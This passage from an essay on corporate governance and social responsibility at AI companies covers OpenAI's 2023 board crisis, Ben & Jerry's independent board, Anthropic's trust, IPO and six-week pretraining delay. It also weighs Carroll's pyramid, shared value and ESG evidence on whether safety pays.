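Humanity has a legitimate claim on companies whose products could harm everyone, and the claim is urgent if the companies' own warnings are right. But humanity has no power over these companies, because it cannot vote for directors, quit or sue, and many of the people who could be harmed have not been born. Mission guardians are meant to represent humanity, but humanity didn't choose them and can't dismiss them. The public benefit corporation adds little pressure of its own, since the form gives a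 board "a flexibility, not a mandate", according to one assessment quoted by TIME in 2024.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board faced the first serious test of its power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit arm, learned of the decision minutes beforehand. When an executive protested that the directors could not have a duty to let the company collapse, one of them answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission.

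Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. By 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to follow him there unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the dismissal. On 22 November the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. Only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats the episode as a sign that guardians will do too little. Hart and Zingales had used "amoral drift" to describe how takeover bids and pressure for profit weaken a company's social commitments. The chapter argues that AI companies guarded against shareholders but overlooked "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a stake in future profits and whom the company can't replace. OpenAI's staff had a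 lot to lose, as investors were pulling out of purchases of employees' shares. When a sale closed three months later, it valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft supplied the computing power, and Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed without it.

This is a problem for stakeholder theory, because employees and suppliers are stakeholders. Giving stakeholders in general more power may weaken the public's position if the most powerful of them want growth. However, the chapter acknowledges that its account of motives is speculative. Staff on fixed salaries might also have revolted against directors who seemed ready to destroy the company.

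Lévesque (2026) reached a broader conclusion in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute that compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lévesque argued that, despite their different legal structures, the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" because they need so much capital. The comparison is useful because Google has no mission guardians, so if it behaves like the other two, their guardians are achieving little. But Anthropic's quarrel with the American government suggests that "all" is too strong.

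### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but warn that they may also do too much. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board on which nine of eleven directors would choose their own successors. The board could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and social mission, while Unilever controlled finance and operations.

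In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board announced, over the objections of the company's owner, Unilever, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract because it did not want its ice cream sold in the occupied Palestinian territories. In response, at least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, which was the opposite of what the board wanted.

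Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble" and see it at OpenAI too. Directors who apparently worried about safety nearly destroyed the company. Most of them lost their seats, and Sutskever and Mira Murati, the technology chief, later left to start rival companies.

Two failures among three companies can't show how often guardians fail. Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail, and admit they don't know why Anthropic has avoided a similar crisis. Fried discloses having been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The cases can also be interpreted differently. Ben & Jerry's board worked without a public breakdown for two decades, and it says it stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the boycott, but it had also just published disappointing results.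 At OpenAI, a board elected by investors might also have dismissed a chief executive it thought was misleading it.

Van den Hoek (2025) reads the Ben & Jerry's case more favourably to guardians. In *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, a student note in New York University's business law journal, van den Hoek argued that the board's independent membership had proved "surprisingly resilient", while Unilever had sidestepped nearly all its promises about how the business would run. The main example of this sidestepping is the permanent rights for the Israeli licensee. Fried and Reiter cite the same deal as evidence that guardians backfire, but it is at least as clear evidence that the owner could ignore them.

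The resilience ended after Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025. The new parent, Magnum, imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned in January 2026 rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the former directors have gone to court over the changes.

Both crises suggest that guardians are most likely to fail when they can start a dispute they can't win. Ben & Jerry's directors could refuse a licence, but Unilever controlled the business. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't keep the staff or replace Microsoft's computers. On this reading, "too little" and "too much" both happen because guardians' legal powers don't give them control of the people and money the company depends on.

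### Structure or leadership at Anthropic

Anthropic's unusual structure doesn't seem to explain why the company refused the terms set by the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced the refusal, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't run the company. OpenAI, whose charter gives safety a firmer priority than Anthropic's does, within days signed an agreement with the department that it said preserved similar limits.

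The structure may have helped indirectly by making it hard for investors to dismiss Amodei for turning business away. But this protection is hard to separate from the founders' influence, because one of the four directors the trust had chosen by April 2026 was his sister and co-founder, Daniela.

Anthropic loosened a safety commitment in the same month as the clash. It had paused work on models it might classify as dangerous, but would no longer do so if a competitor released a comparable or better one, according to a press report cited by Fried and Reiter. The same structure therefore allowed both a costly refusal and a retreat under competition. Leadership explains the refusal better than structure does, though a firmer answer would need a case in which the trust's directors and the chief executive disagreed.

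### Can anyone enforce a duty to humanity?

OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence that someone can hold an AI company to duties beyond profit. In December 2024 the company planned to leave its nonprofit with a large stake but no control. SoftBank, a major investor, had made new funding conditional on removing the company's profit cap. OpenAI removed the cap, but after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California it abandoned the plan to end the nonprofit's control. The two officials also insisted that safety take priority over profit in the new company. Weiss (2026) asks when public authorities should block such rollbacks, and whether they should require other powerful AI start-ups to adopt similar structures.

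The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, began as a charity. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company itself and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who let it pursue unsafe but profitable strategies. The chapter considers tying employees' shares to safety goals, with an outside referee to judge the results, though shares that vest in three years would do little to deter risks that take ten years to appear.

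In *Coming Soon*, a preview of the AI Now report, Lévesque (2026) predicted that going public would further weaken AI companies' incentive to put mission above profit, but would also open them to shareholder activism and stricter duties under securities law. A company can be punished under those duties for misleading investors about its mission, but they don't require it to pursue the mission if it has honestly warned investors that it may not.

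The remaining disagreement goes back to Berle. His successors think that a duty to everyone leaves directors free to do as they please unless some outsider has both the right and a reason to enforce it. Defenders of stakeholder theory can answer that conscience, reputation and pressure from staff also hold executives to their duties, and that legislators could give a public official the job of enforcing those duties where these fail. Two such officials already have part of that job at OpenAI. At Anthropic, most of the people with the right to sue gain when the company earns more.

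## Carroll's pyramid, shared value and ESG: does responsibility pay?

If a company made more money by honouring its duties to outsiders, nobody would have to enforce them. The dye factory's shareholders would want the filter as much as the fishing families do, and Friedman and Freeman would both advise its managers to install it. Business scholars and investors have spent decades looking for such cases, and some AI companies now say that safety is one of them.

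### Carroll's four duties

The management scholar Archie Carroll created the best-known model of corporate social responsibility (CSR), the idea that companies have duties to society beyond making a profit. In 1979 he divided society's expectations of companies into four kinds, and in 1991 he arranged them in a pyramid, with profit at the base, followed by obedience to the law, ethical conduct and, at the top, philanthropy. *Carroll's pyramid of CSR* (Carroll, 2016) explains that society requires profit and obedience to the law, expects ethical conduct and merely desires philanthropy. A company that gives little away may disappoint people, but they don't consider it unethical.

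An AI company's revenue belongs in the bottom layer, because a company that runs out of money can't meet its other duties. Obeying the European Union's AI Act is a legal duty, and testing models for dangers beyond what any law requires is an ethical one. Giving shares away, as Anthropic has done with its Public Benefit Fund, is philanthropy. An act can change layers over time. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for serious risks, so some testing that was voluntary in 2023 is now a legal duty in Europe. Carroll allowed for this by defining the four duties as society's expectations "at a given point in time".

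Friedman could have accepted much of Carroll's pyramid. His rule covers profit and law, and its wider version also covers ethical custom. He would have objected to giving away shareholders' money, and to ethical duties beyond those that people in the trade already treat as binding.

Carroll wanted companies to meet all four duties in his pyramid at the same time. He put profit at the bottom because the other duties depend on it, and he rejected many readers' interpretation that a company attends to ethics once it has made its money. Baden (2016), in *A reconstruction of Carroll’s pyramid of corporate social responsibility*, objected that the pyramid still implies that economic duties come before legal and ethical ones. Executives do seem to rank them that way. Carroll cites a survey in which 241 executives gave economic duties an average weight of 3.5, compared with 2.54 for legal, 2.22 for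 ethical and 1.30 for philanthropic duties.

Carroll's advice to meet all of a company's responsibilities doesn't help a board that can't. Suppose testing a risky model for three more months would cost an AI company's investors $2 billion. If the company's economic duty is only to stay in business, it can still meet that duty while it waits, so the decision rests on ethics. If the duty is to earn shareholders as much as possible, the two duties conflict, and Carroll provides no rule for choosing between them. He wrote that a company must be profitable enough to attract investors and keep operating, which supports the first reading, but he also described the choice as a trade-off that each company makes for itself. He hoped the "business case" for CSR would ease such conflicts, because responsible companies may save money, avoid risks and win customers.

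### Shared value

Michael Porter, a Harvard professor of business strategy, and Mark Kramer, a consultant, built a theory on that hope. In *Creating Shared Value*, a 2011 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, they complained that most companies treated social problems as a side matter for the CSR department. They argued that companies should seek profit by meeting social needs, which they called shared value, and described three ways to do it.

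A company can develop products for unmet needs, as Vodafone did in Kenya with M-Pesa, a service for sending money by mobile phone that signed up 10 million customers in three years. It can also cut waste in its own operations, as Walmart did when it saved $200 million by using less packaging and shortening its lorries' routes. Or it can strengthen the suppliers, roads and schools around it, as the fertiliser maker Yara did by investing in African ports and roads that farmers needed to get its product. An AI company might sell a model that finds new drugs, use less electricity per answer, or train technicians in the towns where it builds data centres.

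Suppose the dye factory's filter costs $1 million a year and also recovers $1.2 million worth of dye. The filter pays for itself, and Porter and Kramer would be right to criticize managers who had never checked. If it recovers only $200,000 worth, the factory loses $800,000 a year by installing it. The families still gain $3 million, but shared value gives the managers no reason to install it.

Andrew Crane, Guido Palazzo, Laura Spence and Dirk Matten pressed this point in the *California Management Review* in 2014. They credited Porter and Kramer with getting executives to take social problems seriously as strategy. But they argued that many decisions remain dilemmas however inventive the manager is, and that a company can pursue easy wins while leaving its worst conflicts with society unaddressed. They also thought it naive to assume that companies obey the law and ordinary ethical standards.

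In a reply printed alongside the article, Porter and Kramer agreed that shared value can't resolve every conflict. They thought it unrealistic to expect companies to set aside their own interests, and argued that businesses will tackle social problems on a large scale only where they can profit from doing so. This is a persuasive defence of looking for profitable solutions first, but it leaves the $800,000 filter to the government, as Friedman did.

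### Two meanings of ESG

Investors also hoped that responsibility would pay. In 2004 the UN Global Compact, a United Nations programme for businesses, published *Who Cares Wins*, a report endorsed by about twenty banks and investment firms. It popularised the term ESG, for the environmental, social and governance factors that investors use to judge companies. The firms argued that companies that handle these factors well avoid trouble, anticipate regulation and earn more for their shareholders, so analysts should consider these factors when valuing shares.

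ESG thus began as advice on protecting investors' money, though many people who buy ESG funds believe they are rewarding companies for doing less harm. A fund can serve the first aim without serving the second. In 2021 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that MSCI, the largest ESG rater, had upgraded McDonald's after dropping carbon emissions from its calculation. McDonald's and its suppliers emitted more greenhouse gas than Portugal, but MSCI had decided that climate change posed no real risk to the company's profits. If a rater judged the dye factory this way, the dumping would not hurt its score unless the fishing families could sue.

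The distinction matters even more for AI, because a rating of risks to the company would leave out most of the harm from a cyberattack that cost the public $10 trillion.

### What the studies show

Gunnar Friede, Timo Busch and Alexander Bassen published the most cited review of the evidence in 2015. They combined earlier reviews covering some 2,200 studies of ESG and financial performance, and found that about 90% of the studies reported a relation that was not negative, a figure that includes neutral and mixed results. Among the studies whose results they could count individually, 48% were positive and 7% negative. Among studies of investment portfolios, which come closest to what a saver would earn, only about 16% were positive.

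Researchers who used different ESG raters may not have measured the same thing. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon (2022) compared the scores that six raters gave to the same companies. The average correlation between two raters was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at above 0.9. More than half of the disagreement arose because raters measured the same attribute in different ways. For example, one rater might judge a company's treatment of workers by its staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits against it. Much of the rest arose because raters looked at different attributes.

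Even with perfect ratings, a correlation would not show that responsibility causes profit. Profitable companies can afford more filters, so the profit may come first. Good managers may also run factories that are both cleaner and more profitable, without either causing the other. In 2015, Caroline Flammer published a better test, which compared companies whose shareholders had narrowly passed a proposal on social responsibility with companies whose shareholders had narrowly rejected one. A difference of a few votes is close to chance, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Passing a proposal raised the share price by about 1.8%. This is evidence that responsibility sometimes pays, but only for proposals that about half of the shareholders already supported, which rarely include ones that would plainly be very expensive for them.

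Newer figures are also inconclusive. Morgan Stanley reported that the median sustainable fund returned 12.5% in the first half of 2025, against 9.2% for traditional funds, after lagging behind them in the previous six months. European shares did better than American ones in early 2025, and sustainable funds hold a lot of European shares. The gap may therefore be due more to where the funds invested than to how responsibly the companies behaved.

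### Does safety sell?

Part of Anthropic's case to investors is that safety attracts customers. In December 2025 Dario Amodei told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that businesses want, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* summarises an interview in which his sister Daniela made the same case, saying that no one asks for a less safe product.

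That is surely true of some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that doesn't leak its clients' data or invent figures, and will pay extra for one. But the bank gains very little if the same model refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen, since that mostly protects people who aren't customers. Similarly, clothing makers will pay more for a dye that doesn't irritate the skin, but not for one that doesn't pollute a river. Success in selling reliability is therefore weak evidence that the market will pay for preventing catastrophes.

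Before the listing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggested that a premium valuation would indicate that the market prefers safety to speed. By then, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, up from $10 billion a year earlier, and its private valuation had overtaken OpenAI's. The shares also rose sharply on their first day. But this is again only a correlation, drawn from a single company, and Anthropic also sells some of the best models for writing software. When its revenue growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, Mowshowitz blamed the practical quality of its models relative to its rivals', and if he is right, customers were responding to performance.

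A reputation for safety also has drawbacks. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). According to Nolan, it also warned that its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that by constantly associating Anthropic with safety, Amodei implies that the whole AI industry is unsafe. Airlines seldom advertise that they are safer than their competitors, probably for a similar reason.

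A company that promotes safety because it attracts customers may drop it when it no longer does. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, interpreted Anthropic's decision to loosen its safety commitments this way, saying the company was shedding a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also thought the company had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

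Amodei's (2026) argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* depends less on customers. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices spread to its rivals. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in that practice. This could work even for kinds of safety that customers ignore, if engineers, who are scarce, care about them.

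Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but doubts how much it achieves. Job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. More seriously, a company that stays at the front to set an example also pushes everyone else to build powerful AI faster. Amodei admits this tension but answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice.

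### Whose risks the prospectus counts

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, applied the distinction between a company's risks and the public's to Anthropic's prospectus. The company spent about 69,800 words, roughly 30% of the document, on risks. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic lists catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue agents as possible costs to itself but does not count the harm to everyone else. The company mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow.

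He proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would tell the public who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. For comparison, he uses a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Its cases include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material.

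Anthropic's lawyers could fairly reply that a prospectus exists to inform investors, and that no Anthropic product harmed any of these three people. But the complaint is stronger against a public benefit corporation than against an ordinary company, and Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's reporting on its public benefit so far describes effort more than results.

He also argues that harm to outsiders will eventually matter to investors, because they may end up paying for it. But they probably won't pay most of the cost of the worst harms. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The case for a Public Risk Statement is therefore strongest where it doesn't rely on shareholders' interests.

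### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment before it trained a more powerful model. Security here mainly means protecting the model's weights, the numbers a thief could use to run it. Alignment means getting the model to behave as its developers intend.

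Anthropic's CEO wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from teams that advance its models.

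Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland expected more from another step, which Amodei announced as an experiment: Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

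Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks is what Anthropic may lose to its competitors and two to three days is the time the world gains. A company can give up a lot for a small public benefit. But the estimate leaves out the benefit of a model that is harder to steal and better behaved, which was Anthropic's stated purpose.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a sham on this scale. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so Friedman might have considered part of the delay ordinary good management. It is harder to argue that Anthropic gave up nothing by transferring 100 engineers, since they could have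 been improving the next product.

### When safety costs more than it earns

A law can reduce what safety costs a company by holding its rivals to the same rules. Suppose the AI company gives up $2 billion by testing for three more months, and $1.5 billion of that is business that rivals would take in the meantime. If every company had to run the same tests, the cost would fall to $0.5 billion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. He noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. His November essay therefore proposed legislation.

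The three views differ on what a company should do until such a law exists. A follower of Friedman would release the model if law and ethical custom allow it. Porter and Kramer would look for a safer version that also makes money, and have no further advice if there isn't one. Carroll would say the company already has an ethical duty to avoid harm, whether or not its rivals honour theirs.

Amodei's position lies between these. Anthropic will bear some costs alone, but he thinks stopping would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company won't slow the frontier on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. Amodei wants a legal speed limit on a process close to this.

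Supporters of this position can point to the estimate of two to three days. If one company's restraint gains so little time, it may do more good by staying in the lead, where it can influence rivals and lawmakers. But every company in the race can reason this way about the others, and each could then justify almost any release. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment. His critics hold that a company may not impose a grave risk on people who never agreed to it, and that it should accept losing its lead if safety requires it.
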